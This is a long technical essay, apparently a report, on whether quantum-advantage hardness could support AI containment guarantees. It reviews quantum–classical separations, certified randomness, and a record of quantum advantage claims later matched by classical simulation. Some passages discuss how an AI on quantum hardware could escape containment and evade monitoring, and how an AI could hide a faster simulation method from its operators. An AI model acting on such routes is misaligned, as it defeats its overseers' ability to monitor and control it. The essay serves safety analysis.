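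These results therefore place no useful limit on an AI. Every computer chip has more than three layers of gates, and Bravyi and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer can solve their problem in polynomial time. *Quantum Advantage from Sampling Shallow Circuits* (2025) explains that an unconditional separation requires a classical model for which theorists can already prove lower bounds, and they can prove them only for weak models.

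### Twelve qubits against 62 bits

Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources*, tested a limit on memory instead. Their task has two stages:

1. The device receives a description of a random 12-qubit quantum state. It may then keep only a limited amount of information.
2. The device receives a randomly chosen measurement. It must produce a 12-bit string that this measurement would be likely to give.

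A quantum computer can prepare the state, store it in 12 qubits and measure it. A classical computer has to store information that will be useful for whichever measurement comes, and the state has 2^12 = 4,096 amplitudes. Random guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect quantum computer scores about 1. In 10,000 trials, a machine built by the company Quantinuum scored an average of 0.427. By the theorem, any classical method with that score needs at least 78 bits of memory. After allowing for statistical error, Kretschmer and colleagues give a minimum of 62 bits and describe a classical method that needs no more than 382.

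No future classical algorithm can close this gap, because the lower bound applies to every classical method. The remaining doubts concern the experiment. For example, the equipment generated the random choice of measurement before it prepared the state, so in principle the quantum processor could have had access to that choice.

But 382 bits is only 48 bytes, less memory than a cheap pocket calculator has. A perfect score with 26 qubits would require at least 1.1 million bits, or about 140 kilobytes. If the minimum kept roughly doubling with each extra qubit, it would take about 43 qubits to exceed 16 gigabytes, the size of the parameters of the small language model Llama-3-8B. The people setting the task would have to generate and process the description of a random 43-qubit state, which contains about nine trillion amplitudes, so they would need far more classical memory than they were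 trying to deny the AI.

Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, on up to 55 qubits, in *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality*. A referee secretly divides all n-bit strings into two equal sets and sends the player a quantum state that combines every string in one set. The player must name a string from the other set. Measuring the state reveals one string, so a classical player can rule out only that one. With two-bit strings this gives a 2/3 chance of success, but with 37-bit strings the chance is barely above half. A quantum player can first convert the state into one that combines the strings in the other set and then measure it, which works every time on a perfect machine. Starr (2026) reports in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* that Quantinuum's hardware beat the classical limit in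 every experiment.

The classical player loses this game because it lacks information, not computing power. A classical computer that knew the referee's rule for dividing the strings could answer immediately. Even without the rule, about n copies of the state in each round would be enough to work it out.

### Shor's algorithm

Larger quantum advantages depend on the assumption that certain problems are hard for classical computers. The best-known example comes from Peter Shor's algorithm, which factors numbers in polynomial time. To factor 15, the algorithm takes the powers of another number, such as 7, and keeps only the remainders after division by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, repeating every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 7^2 = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 share factors with 15, since 48 is divisible by 3 and 50 by 5.

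If the number is hundreds of digits long, the sequence usually runs far too long before repeating for a classical computer to step through it. A quantum computer can find the repeat length by making the wrong lengths cancel, much as in Simon's problem, which gave Shor the idea. Anyone can compute Shor's function, so it doesn't require an oracle as Simon's problem does.

The number field sieve is the best published classical method for factoring large numbers. By its standard running-time formula, doubling the length of an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits makes the work about a billion times greater. For the same doubling, the work for Shor's quantum algorithm grows only about eightfold. However, nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible.

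Some other apparent quantum speedups have already disappeared. Several quantum algorithms for machine learning seemed exponentially faster than classical ones until Ewin Tang and later researchers found classical methods that were only polynomially slower.

Even if factoring is hard for classical computers, Shor's algorithm mainly helps someone trying to open a lock based on factoring. The defender who made the lock by multiplying two secret primes already knows the factors and doesn't need a quantum computer to find them.

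### Sampling

Shor's algorithm needs a much larger and more reliable machine than any in the experiments above. Researchers who wanted a demonstration sooner turned to sampling, in which a quantum computer runs a random circuit and reports the string of bits it measures. Some strings are more likely than others because the paths reinforce or cancel. The task is to produce strings with those probabilities.

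There is a strong argument that no classical computer can do this exactly in polynomial time for every circuit:

1. Suppose a classical program could do it, using random bits. The probability of each output would be the fraction of random-bit strings that lead the program to it.
2. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 how to estimate such a fraction closely with the help of a device that solves NP problems. This puts the estimate within a low level of the polynomial hierarchy.
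3. For a quantum circuit, estimating the probability this closely is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, because positive and negative amplitudes can almost cancel.
4. Seinosuke Toda proved that an exact count of this kind is enough to solve every problem in the hierarchy. Every level would then be no harder than the low level in step 2, which theorists describe as a collapse of the hierarchy.

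Most theorists think the polynomial hierarchy is very unlikely to collapse. Still, assuming that it does not collapse is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because the hierarchy could collapse to a level above NP even if P ≠ NP.

Real quantum computers make errors, so a fair comparison allows a classical computer to make them too. Its errors could fall on exactly the outputs whose probabilities are hard to estimate. To rule this out, the argument needs a further conjecture, that typical output probabilities are also hard to estimate. One version of the experiment uses photons, and its amplitudes are permanents of matrices. Lipton's theorem shows that typical permanents are about as hard to compute exactly as the worst ones, but nobody has proved the same for estimates.

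Claiming a quantum advantage for a very noisy machine requires another assumption, that no fast classical program can score as high on the same test. In 2019, for example, Google's 53-qubit processor scored about 0.002 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect machine scores 1. Benedetti and colleagues note that the usual assumption of this kind is unproved. They also cite simulations suggesting that, with realistic noise, any speedup will last only up to a few hundred qubits.

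These arguments all concern how fast computing time grows with problem size, so they do not show that a particular 53-qubit circuit is infeasible to simulate on a classical computer. Classical simulations later matched several of the claimed quantum advantages.

### Certified randomness

A guarantee based on the quantum–classical gap would take f in the containment argument to be a computation that a quantum computer can do quickly and a classical one cannot, and would assume that the AI has only classical hardware. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, suggest two uses for such a gap. An overseer with a quantum computer could base an AI's reward on a probability distribution the AI cannot compute, which would make the reward harder to manipulate. The overseer could also use the quantum computer to check work that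 the AI could not feasibly check itself.

The most developed example so far is certified randomness. Many security methods, including one-time pads and interactive proofs, need random bits that an attacker cannot predict. If the bits come from an untrusted machine, its operator might have chosen them in advance. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, tested a protocol that limits this kind of cheating:

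1. The client generates random circuits for 56 qubits and sends them to the server in small batches.
2. The server must return one output string for each circuit, taking no more than 2.2 seconds on average.
3. The client picks some of the circuits at random, calculates the correct probabilities on a supercomputer, and checks that the server's strings tend to be likely ones.
4. If the server passes, the client condenses its strings into a shorter list of nearly perfect random bits.

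The protocol works because the server has too little time to simulate the circuits. Frontier, the world's most powerful supercomputer at the time of the experiment, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate each one. Four Frontiers working for 2.2 seconds could reach an accuracy of only about 9%, below the 30% needed to pass. A server that passes must therefore have run at least some of the circuits on a quantum computer, whose measurement results nobody can predict.

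Quantinuum's machine returned 30,010 valid strings and scored 32%. From these strings, Liu and colleagues certified 71,313 bits of randomness, about one bit per second of machine time. Checking took a lot of computation. The client tested 1,522 circuits on four supercomputers, which by a rough calculation took the equivalent of 34 hours at a combined speed of 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second.

The certified amount depends on how much classical computing power the server might have. With the error parameter set at one in a million, the results were as follows:

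| Assumed power of the adversary | Bits certified |
|---|---|
| 1 Frontier | about 200,000 |
| 2 Frontiers | about 150,000 |
| 4 Frontiers | 71,313 |
| 6 Frontiers | practically none |

Six Frontiers is no longer an extreme assumption, because the largest AI data centres already have more computing power than that. An H100 graphics processor has a peak speed of 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second. At the 45% efficiency that Liu and colleagues measured on Frontier, about 180,000 H100s would match six Frontiers.

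A better algorithm would have the same effect as a bigger computer. If an adversary had four Frontiers and a secret simulation method 1.5 times as fast as the published one, almost nothing would be certified. A 1.5-fold speedup is a margin of about 0.6 bits of security, compared with the 128 bits common in cryptography. Larger circuits would not help much, because the client has to simulate some of them too.

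Liu and colleagues note that if a faster method of exact simulation became public, the client could use it too, and the two sides' gains would cancel out. A faster method of approximate simulation might help only a cheating server. Their analysis covers only servers that either run a circuit honestly on a quantum computer or simulate it with the best published methods, but a strong optimiser might find a different strategy.

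The protocol has an advantage over encryption because its assumption only has to hold for a few seconds. An encrypted file may have to stay secret for decades, and a new algorithm could expose it at any time. A simulation method discovered next year would not make last year's certified bits predictable, unless the server secretly had the method when it generated them.

### Quantum hardware does not box an AI

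Sevilla and Moreno explain why running an AI on a quantum computer does not contain it. A quantum computation has to stay undisturbed because any interaction with the outside world at least partly destroys the combination of states it relies on. But an AI that accepts losing part of its quantum state can still interact with the outside.

The operators would also struggle to detect such an escape. Part of the state might look classical because it had interacted with the outside, or because every path in the computation gave it the same value. Measuring the state to find out would disturb it. Monitoring is also harder because nobody can copy a quantum state or efficiently read it while the computation runs. Unexplained encryption might be a warning sign on a classical computer, but a quantum AI could have an innocent reason for hiding information in its state. Sevilla and Moreno suggest building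 a tripwire into the quantum program, but leave open how to do it.

### If the AI can use a quantum computer

Any guarantee that depends on f being infeasible for classical computers fails once the AI can use a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. Liu and colleagues used Quantinuum's machine over the internet, and an AI might rent time on such a machine or persuade someone to run its circuits. The operators would have to block every route to quantum hardware, so the scheme would depend on ordinary isolation as well as mathematics. Certified randomness is an exception because it assumes that the server may have a perfect quantum computer.

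Some cryptographers are trying to use the theory of quantum advantage to defend against quantum attackers as well. *Founding Quantum Cryptography on Quantum Advantage* (Khurana, 2024) starts from the conjectures behind the sampling experiments. It shows that if at least one of them is true, and quantum computers cannot efficiently count the solutions to NP problems, then a quantum computer can generate a puzzle together with its solution that no quantum computer can feasibly solve from the puzzle alone. Under the same assumptions, quantum bit commitments, which lock in a choice without revealing it, are also possible.

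These tools could exist even if the polynomial hierarchy collapsed and one-way functions did not exist. Both assumptions are unproved, and the defenders would need quantum computers. But an AI could not defeat the tools merely by getting a quantum computer, because the counting assumption already allows for an attacker that has one.

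## How often were claimed quantum advantages later simulated classically?

Classical computers have fully matched seven of 17 prominent claims of quantum advantage and parts of three more. The other seven had not been matched as of late 2026. Each of the 17 claims was that a quantum device had done something no classical computer could do with a feasible amount of computing. None of the teams could prove this, so they estimated how long the best known classical method would take. A containment guarantee based on a hardness assumption needs the same kind of estimate, and this record shows how often such estimates hold up when other researchers try to beat them.

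Three papers review most of the claims in the table below: *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026), *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) and *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026). "Matched" means a classical computer has reproduced the quantum device's result at least as accurately. "Partly matched" means it has done so only for smaller cases or for part of the task. GPUs are graphics processors.

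| First claimed | Device and task | Classical cost stated then | Best later simulation | Delay | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | Google Sycamore, 53 qubits, random circuits | 10,000 years | Better samples in less time than the device took | 2 years to the first full GPU run, nearly 5 to beat the device | Matched |
| Dec 2020 | Jiuzhang 1.0 and its successors to 2023, photons | 10^14 times the device's time (for 1.0) | Tensor networks that exploit photon loss | 2.5 years | Matched |
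| June 2021 | Zuchongzhi 2.1, 56 qubits, random circuits | 8 years | None, but feasible in days on thousands of GPUs | – | Standing |
| June 2022 | Borealis, photons | 9,000 years per sample | Tensor networks that exploit photon loss | 1 year | Matched |
| Apr 2023 | Google's 70-qubit chip, then Willow in 2024, random circuits | 10^25 years (for Willow) | None | – | Standing |
| June 2023 | IBM Eagle, 127 qubits, simulated magnet | More memory than any computer has | Seconds on a laptop | Weeks | Matched |
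| Mar 2024 | D-Wave annealers, up to 567 qubits, simulated magnets | Millions of years | Smaller and simpler cases | 1 year | Partly matched |
| June 2024 | Quantinuum, 56 qubits, then 98 in 2026, random circuits | Beyond the best known methods | None | – | Standing |
| Dec 2024 | Zuchongzhi 3.0, 83 qubits, random circuits | 6.4 billion years | None | – | Standing |
| Aug 2025 | Jiuzhang 4.0, photons | 10^42 years | None | – | Standing |
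| Oct 2025 | Google Willow, 65 qubits, Quantum Echoes | About 3 years | None with a known error | – | Standing |
| Oct 2025 | Quantinuum, simulated electrons | Beyond exact simulation | The case without interactions | 6 months | Partly matched |
| Oct 2025 | Quantinuum, peaked circuits | Years | The published circuits | 6 months | Matched |
| By mid-2026 | IBM, 70-qubit graph state | Up to 10^25 seconds | 21 minutes on eight GPUs | A year at most | Matched |
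| July 2026 | IBM and Chicago, 70 qubits in a line | Beyond leading methods | Output probabilities in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs | Weeks | Partly matched |
| Aug 2026 | IBM and Chicago, 64 qubits in a ring | Beyond leading methods | 14 minutes on eight GPUs | 3 months | Matched |
| Nov 2026 | IBM and Chicago, revised ring | Beyond the method that matched the first ring | None | – | Standing |

### Weak baselines

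Google made the first of these claims in 2019. Its Sycamore chip ran random circuits and returned a million bit strings in 200 seconds. Google estimated that a classical machine with a million processor cores would take 10,000 years to produce strings of the same quality.

That figure applied to one particular algorithm. IBM replied almost at once that a supercomputer could finish in two and a half days if it stored the whole quantum state on its hard disks. The state has 2^53 amplitudes, which take up about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each. IBM never ran the calculation, but other teams found less demanding methods. In 2021 one team produced a million strings in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs, with a slightly higher score than Google's. In 2024 another team used 1,432 GPUs to finish faster than Sycamore.

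A baseline can also be weak because the quantum computer gets its data in a more convenient form. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers. Its running time grew only with a power of the logarithm of the size of the table of customer preferences. Known classical methods took time roughly proportional to the size itself, so the quantum speedup looked exponential. Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate supervised by Scott Aaronson, set out to prove that no classical method could match the quantum algorithm, but in 2018 found one whose running time also grew only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

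The quantum algorithm requires the table to be stored so that the computer can load a row as a quantum state, with amplitudes proportional to the entries. Measuring that state picks an entry with probability proportional to the square of the entry. For a row containing 3, 4 and 0, the probabilities are 9/25, 16/25 and 0. Tang noticed that the same storage also lets a classical program pick entries with those probabilities. From a modest number of these samples, the program can build a small table that resembles the large one closely enough to make recommendations.

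Tang's method was at first far too slow to be practical, but it removed the exponential gap. Researchers call this process dequantisation.

### Limited entanglement

Describing n qubits normally takes 2^n amplitudes. If the qubits are only weakly entangled, a tensor network can describe them with far fewer numbers. The four amplitudes of two qubits can be arranged in a 2×2 table, with a row for each value of the first qubit and a column for each value of the second.

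- If all four amplitudes are 1/2, the table is one column multiplied by one row. The qubits are independent, and a computer can store each one separately.
- If the amplitudes of 00 and 11 are 1/√2 and the others are 0, the table is the sum of two such products and cannot be written as one. The qubits are entangled.

The number of products needed is called the bond dimension, written χ. The simplest tensor network, a matrix product state, puts the qubits in a line and links each to the next. It stores n qubits using about 2nχ^2 numbers. For 127 qubits and χ = 64, that is about a million numbers instead of 1.7 × 10^38. But χ can double with every extra bit of entanglement between the two sides of a link, so strongly entangled states soon become too large to store.

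In 2023 IBM used its 127-qubit Eagle processor to simulate a magnet hit by repeated pulses. IBM presented the result as evidence that the device was useful and reported that classical methods failed in the hardest cases. It estimated that a matrix product state would need a bond dimension of about 10^13 for the longest circuit.

Much of the difficulty came from forcing a two-dimensional chip onto a line, which puts neighbouring qubits far apart. Within weeks, other researchers built networks with the same layout as the chip. That layout has few short loops, so the area around any one qubit resembles a branching tree, and a fast approximation called belief propagation works well on trees. One team reproduced IBM's five-step circuits in under ten seconds on a laptop, and another needed about two seconds for each data point. Nobody had exact answers for the 20-step circuits, and the classical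 methods disagreed at some settings. Kshetrimayum and colleagues, who report these figures, are not neutral, because they work for a company that develops tensor-network software and three of them helped write the two-second simulation.

D-Wave's claim has been harder to overturn. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) simulated spin glasses, magnets whose parts pull in conflicting directions. They used quantum annealers, which gradually change the forces between qubits instead of running a circuit of gates. They estimated that simulating the largest cases classically with matrix product states would need millions of years on the Frontier supercomputer and about 700 petabytes of storage.

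Two groups replied with classical simulations in March 2025. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) again matched the network to the layout of the magnet. Their errors were smaller than the annealer's on two layouts and about the same on a third. In *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, Mauron and Carleo (2025) described the state with a formula whose adjustable parameters change over time. The computation this method requires grows only polynomially with the size of the magnet.

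In their *Comment on* the first of these papers, King, Nocera and colleagues (2025) noted that the replies had left out the most densely connected layout, the largest three-dimensional magnets and the longest runs. Tindall's group had simulated up to 54 qubits in three dimensions, against D-Wave's 567. King and colleagues wrote that "polynomial scaling does not imply practicality", and calculated that one of their reported measurements would take hundreds of thousands of processor-years with the new method at full size.

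The gap has since narrowed. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) covers all four main layouts. Wiersema also co-wrote D-Wave's original paper. The new simulations were about as accurate as the annealer wherever reliable reference answers existed, although the cubic layout caused difficulty at larger sizes. On a densely connected magnet of 72 qubits, they differed from the annealer's results by about 7.6%.

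The simulations took hundreds of GPU-hours, while the annealer took seconds. The computation needed for the slowest step grows with the sixth power of the number of qubits, so going from 72 qubits to 567 would multiply it by about 240,000. Wiersema considers the largest cases impractical because of the computation the present method needs, but points out that a better method might need less.

### Noise

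A quantum device's errors make its output easier to imitate. Sycamore's fidelity, which measures how close its state came to the intended one, was only about 0.002, so the team that matched it in 2021 could use an approximate simulation. The team cut eight connections in its tensor network, and each cut halved both the fidelity and the number of cases to add up. That left a fidelity of 1/256, or about 0.004, still higher than Sycamore's.

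Photon experiments have been more vulnerable to classical simulation. In Gaussian boson sampling, specially prepared light passes through a network of mirrors, and detectors record where the photons come out. Many photons are lost on the way. In 2023 Changhun Oh and colleagues showed that, after heavy losses, most of the remaining light behaves like ordinary laser light, which a classical computer can simulate easily, so a tensor network has to handle only the small quantum remainder. Their simulations came closer to the ideal output than the experiments had. According to Hangleiter, researchers have now simulated every boson sampling experiment except the recent Jiuzhang 4.0.

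Hagar (2026), in *The NISQ Trap*, argues that classical simulations of this kind were bound to happen. NISQ ("noisy intermediate-scale quantum") devices lack full error correction. In Hagar's account, they can run only short circuits or circuits with a lot of mathematical structure, which are the circuits that classical algorithms handle best. For example, the Quantinuum experiment on simulated electrons started with the electrons in pairs, which suited the hardware. Six months later, a classical algorithm used the pairing to reproduce the part of the experiment in which the electrons do not interact. The algorithm would need about 10^25 samples to reproduce the part with interactions, so that part of the claim stands.

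Hagar also cites theorems about noise. One shows that if the error rate stays above a fixed level as circuits grow, noise erases the effect of all but the last few layers on any measured average. Another gives a fast classical algorithm for noisy random circuits. Hagar thinks it settled the question of Google's Willow experiment, although nobody has reproduced the experiment's samples.

In July 2026, Aaronson replied in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that the second algorithm needs time exponential in the circuit's depth. Hagar answered in the comments that the time is exponential only in the depth that survives the noise, given an assumption about how quickly correlations decay, but conceded that it is an open question whether the current experiments fall within the algorithm's practical range. Those experiments still produce a measurable signal, which suggests that noise has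 not yet erased the early layers of their circuits. A theorem about ever larger circuits at a fixed noise level also doesn't show how to simulate a particular 70-qubit circuit, so the claims of quantum advantage stand for now.

### Scores without the task

The usual score for random circuits is the linear cross-entropy. To calculate it, a classical computer finds the ideal probability of each string the device returned, averages these probabilities, multiplies the average by 2^n, where n is the number of qubits, and subtracts 1. A perfect device scores about 1 on a large random circuit, and random guessing scores 0.

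A program can score well without sampling correctly. Suppose a two-bit circuit should give its four strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A perfect device returns strings whose average probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365, and scores 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46. A program that always gives the most likely string scores 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, even though it never returns the other three.

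Something similar had happened with Sycamore's circuits earlier in 2021. A team calculated the probabilities of large batches of related strings and kept the most likely ones. Its million strings scored 0.739, over 300 times Sycamore's score, but few people accepted them as a simulation because they were correlated with one another.

Other programs, called spoofers, break the circuit into small pieces that are easy to simulate. They run in polynomial time and can reach scores of the same order of magnitude as some experiments. But their scores fall faster than the quantum chips' scores as circuits get deeper. Hangleiter puts the decay rate at 0.4 to 0.5 per layer for spoofers and 0.2 to 0.4 for the Google and Zuchongzhi chips. After 20 layers, a rate of 0.45 leaves a score of about 0.0001 (e^−9), and a rate of 0.3 leaves about 0.0025 (e^−6). The chips are therefore ahead, but nobody has proved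 that spoofers cannot improve.

Hangleiter avoids the problem by defining the task as preparing a single state of sufficient fidelity, which an experimenter could then measure in any of several ways. Spoofers fail this test because the states behind their output have almost no fidelity. But an observer who sees only the strings cannot tell whether such a state existed. The definition therefore requires some trust in the people running the device, which an overseer checking an untrusted AI would not have.

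In 2008 Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed a test for this situation. The tester hides a secret string in an IQP circuit, a simple type of quantum circuit. About 85% of the strings from a real quantum computer satisfy an equation involving the secret, compared with half of random strings and 75% of strings from the best classical strategy they knew. Shepherd and Bremner posted a sample circuit with a $25 prize.

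The test lasted 11 years, until Gregory Kahanamoku-Meyer showed in 2019 that an ordinary computer can recover the secret from the circuit, even with hundreds of qubits. He also published the secret of the prize circuit. Someone who has the secret can write down strings that pass the test without simulating the circuit. Bremner and two colleagues proposed a repaired version in August 2023, which David Gross and Dominik Hangleiter broke that December.

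### Tests that make simulation easier

It is hard to show that a quantum device ran a circuit correctly if nobody can simulate that circuit. Experimenters have therefore added structure that lets them check the result, and classical programmers have used the same structure in their simulations.

A peaked circuit outputs one string much more often than any other, and its designer knows which, so the answer is easy to check. A team from the company BlueQubit ran such circuits on a Quantinuum machine in October 2025 and estimated that the largest would take a supercomputer years to simulate. *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports that the published circuits can be simulated classically, but leaves open whether better ones could resist simulation. For another peaked circuit, Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page lists an IBM machine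 that found the string in 633 seconds, plus 197 seconds of classical computing. A classical program found it in 2,400 seconds on one GPU.

The tracker is a public website, launched in November 2025, where teams post circuits and results for others to challenge. It has already produced one rapid exchange. On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) announced an experiment with the University of Chicago that it said went beyond leading classical methods and gave good reason to trust the answers. The team began with Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently, to measure how well the device ran them. Extra check qubits flagged errors, and the team discarded every flagged run. It then added 468 T gates, which make a Clifford circuit hard to simulate, in places where the checks would still work.

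Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) responded in August with *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. Their simulation swept along the line of 70 qubits from one end to the other instead of following the circuit forward in time. This limited the largest table to 2^35 numbers, regardless of the number of T gates. IBM's own search for an efficient order of calculation had found one that needed 2^43 numbers, 256 times as many. On 256 GPUs, they calculated the ideal probabilities of all 2,051 of IBM's output strings in 37.3 minutes. They did not generate new strings, but estimated that doing so at IBM's quality would take 10.6 minutes, compared with 16.1 minutes on IBM's device.

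IBM's team then joined the qubits into a ring, so a simulation had no end to sweep from. In November, Qiu and colleagues matched that version too, using eight GPUs. They produced the same number of strings as the device in 864 seconds, compared with its 870. Their fidelity was at least 0.908, while the device's guaranteed fidelity was 0.349.

They also found why the ring was easy to simulate. A T gate leaves the checks undisturbed only where they would miss a certain kind of error. Good checks miss few errors, particularly early in the circuit, so 278 of the 314 T gates ended up in the last ten of the 73 layers. A gate near the end has little time to affect other qubits and adds little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit.

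An earlier IBM experiment, without T gates, had a different weakness. Its 70 qubits were as entangled as possible, which makes simulation with a matrix product state impractical. But when two halves of a system are fully entangled, measuring one half gives completely random bits. Qiu and colleagues therefore drew 35 bits at random and calculated the resulting state of the other 35 qubits, which has 2^35 amplitudes and fits into the memory of two GPUs. Generating and checking 1,726 strings took 1,265 seconds, compared with 1,950 seconds on the device.

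Within a week of the result for the ring, the experimenters posted a new circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. The methods that Qiu and colleagues used cannot simulate it, but its guaranteed fidelity is 0.162, less than half that of the circuit it replaced. Qiu and colleagues describe a tension between making a circuit checkable and making it hard to simulate classically. They also give counterexamples showing that this tension is not a general law, and they leave open whether a better design could achieve both.

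### The claims that stand

Random-circuit sampling has the best record. Of the five entries in the table, only Sycamore's has been simulated classically. Hangleiter estimates that simulating the 56-qubit Zuchongzhi circuits of 2021 would take about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, or a few days on a machine with thousands of GPUs. Later circuits are much harder to simulate, and years of effort have not produced a fundamentally better method than the ones used to simulate Sycamore.

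Devices have also improved. Sycamore made errors in about 0.6% of its two-qubit gates and had a fidelity of 0.2%. Quantinuum's machines make errors in about 0.15% of theirs and have a fidelity of around 10%. D-Wave's team responded to its critics by extending one of its simulations from 432 qubits to 3,367.

Aaronson thinks the sampling experiments established quantum advantage beyond reasonable doubt around 2024, barring a breakthrough in classical algorithms. Hangleiter agrees that quantum advantage has been achieved. He compares the experiments to the tests of quantum entanglement in the 1980s, which convinced most physicists even though it took decades to close every loophole. But fewer than half of the researchers he informally asked believed that anyone had achieved quantum advantage. Many remembered that classical computers had caught up with Sycamore, but they had not followed the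 later experiments.

The remaining doubt is mainly about how to check the results. Nobody can calculate the score of the largest circuits, so experimenters estimate it from smaller or simpler ones. For Sycamore, a later calculation confirmed the estimate.

Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, published in October 2025, produces a number instead of random strings. The device runs a circuit forward, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backward and measures how far the disturbance has spread. Google reported that this took 2.1 hours for each 65-qubit circuit and would take the Frontier supercomputer 13,000 times as long.

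Hagar accepts this as the one clear exception to the pattern but raises two doubts. Google had to scale up the measured values about twentyfold to correct for noise, and it checked them against exact answers only up to 40 qubits. Google's own paper also describes a classical shortcut that takes minutes to hours, which Google rejected because nobody can tell how large its error is at 65 qubits. Google's own result can't be checked against an exact answer at that size either. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) tested the method that had simulated IBM's Eagle experiment and found that Google's circuits create too much entanglement for it.

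Some claims are too new to count. On the day of the Chicago announcement, IBM also announced a simulation of a quantum material, done with the company Algorithmiq, and listed a third result from Qedma, RIKEN and BlueQubit. PostQuantum notes that the tracker treats all three as candidates that need more testing. In September, *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, 2026) described a further IBM result that might take a classical computer a century to compute.

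### How far to trust the count

Seven of the 17 claims in the table (41%) were matched, but the percentage depends on which claims the table includes. Hagar counts more than 30 announcements from four American companies since 2018, and more than 40 with the Chinese ones. IBM reported that the tracker alone had received 30 submissions. The table includes the claims that drew the most attention, which other researchers also had the most reason to challenge.

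It also groups some experiments together. Listing each Jiuzhang machine separately would add two matched claims, but the same algorithm simulated all of the machines. The four recent IBM entries aren't independent either, since each of the last two was a response to a successful simulation.

Classical computers have matched four of the six entries that began before 2024 and three of the 11 that began since. Researchers have had longer to challenge the older claims, so classical computers will probably match some of the newer ones too. But researchers rarely publish failed attempts at simulation, so they have probably put more effort into simulating the surviving claims than the literature shows.

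Hagar's tally is much harsher, with all but one of the flagship claims failing within 18 months. This is partly because it also counts as failures claims that rest on structure classical computers can exploit and claims that a theorem is supposed to cover, even if nobody has reproduced the result classically. The 18-month limit is also doubtful. The first full simulation of Sycamore's task came two years after the claim, and the first Jiuzhang experiment was not simulated for two and a half years. Hagar drafted the article with AI assistance and checked the references by hand. Aaronson calls it purely polemical.

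### What the record implies for a security margin

The size of the errors matters more for containment than the number of claimed advantages that were later simulated classically. Google estimated that a classical simulation of Sycamore would take 10,000 years, but the time fell to less than 200 seconds, a factor of at least 1.6 billion. That is a loss of about 31 bits of security in under five years, although some of it came from using more and faster hardware. For IBM's 70-qubit graph state, the highest estimate was 10^25 seconds and the simulation eventually took 1,265 seconds, a loss of about 73 bits within a year. A 128-bit cipher that lost 73 bits would have 55 left, and an attacker making 10^18 trials a second could try every remaining key in about 0.04 seconds.

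These problems were new and little studied, and the experimenters had chosen them partly because their hardware could run them. Established ciphers have had far more scrutiny, but a containment scheme based on quantum advantage would use problems of the newer kind. The certified randomness experiment, for example, had a margin of only about 0.6 bits.

The predicted growth rates have proved more accurate than the time estimates. The computation needed to simulate random circuits still grows exponentially, and the new method for graph states only halves the exponent. It needs 256 gigabytes of memory for 70 qubits, 8 terabytes for 80 and 256 terabytes for 90. A defender could therefore restore the margin over classical simulation with a somewhat larger circuit, but each extra qubit and gate adds noise, and the overseer still has to check the result.

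The record is also least encouraging on verification. Most of the surviving claims concern random circuits, and nobody can directly verify the outputs of the largest ones. The tests designed to be easy to check have mostly failed, including both IQP tests, the first peaked circuits and two of IBM's circuits with built-in checks. Quantum Echoes is a partial exception, since a second quantum computer could repeat the measurement. An overseer using a hard problem against an untrusted AI would need one that is easy to check and stays hard.

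When a successful simulation was published, IBM's team could post a harder circuit within a week. The operators of a containment scheme might get no such warning, because an AI that found a faster method would have no reason to publish it. Small groups overturned these quantum advantage claims, often in only weeks or months, and a strong optimiser would probably need less time.

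## How have hard problems in cryptography fared, before and after AI?

No published AI attack breaks a cipher or signature scheme in wide use. In 2026, AI systems badly weakened one candidate for a US standard and helped people set two factoring records. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but they kept the details secret.

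These events vary in severity. A full break lets an attacker defeat the system in actual use with a feasible amount of computation. More often, a better method removes part of the security margin but still needs too much computation to be practical. Better hardware or software can also make an existing method faster, and some reported attacks turn out not to work.

| Date | Target | Result | Type of event |
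|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | RSA-129, a 129-digit number | Volunteers found the factors in about eight months, against a forecast of 40 quadrillion years | Lost margin and faster computing |
| 2019 | LCS35, a time-lock puzzle | A programmer solved it in 3.5 years, against a forecast of 35 | Faster computing |
| 2022 | SIKE, a candidate standard | Two researchers recovered a key in about an hour on one computer | Full break |
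| July 2026 | HAWK, a candidate standard | The cost of attacking a small version fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps | Lost margin |
| July 2026 | AES with 7 of its 10 rounds | The best attack became 200 to 800 times faster | Lost margin, in a weakened version only |
| Aug 2026 | Lattice problems | A claimed fast quantum algorithm had gaps in its proof | False alarm |
| Aug 2026 | Classic McEliece | A new method tells public keys from random data in about 2^114 steps | Lost margin, though its meaning is in dispute |
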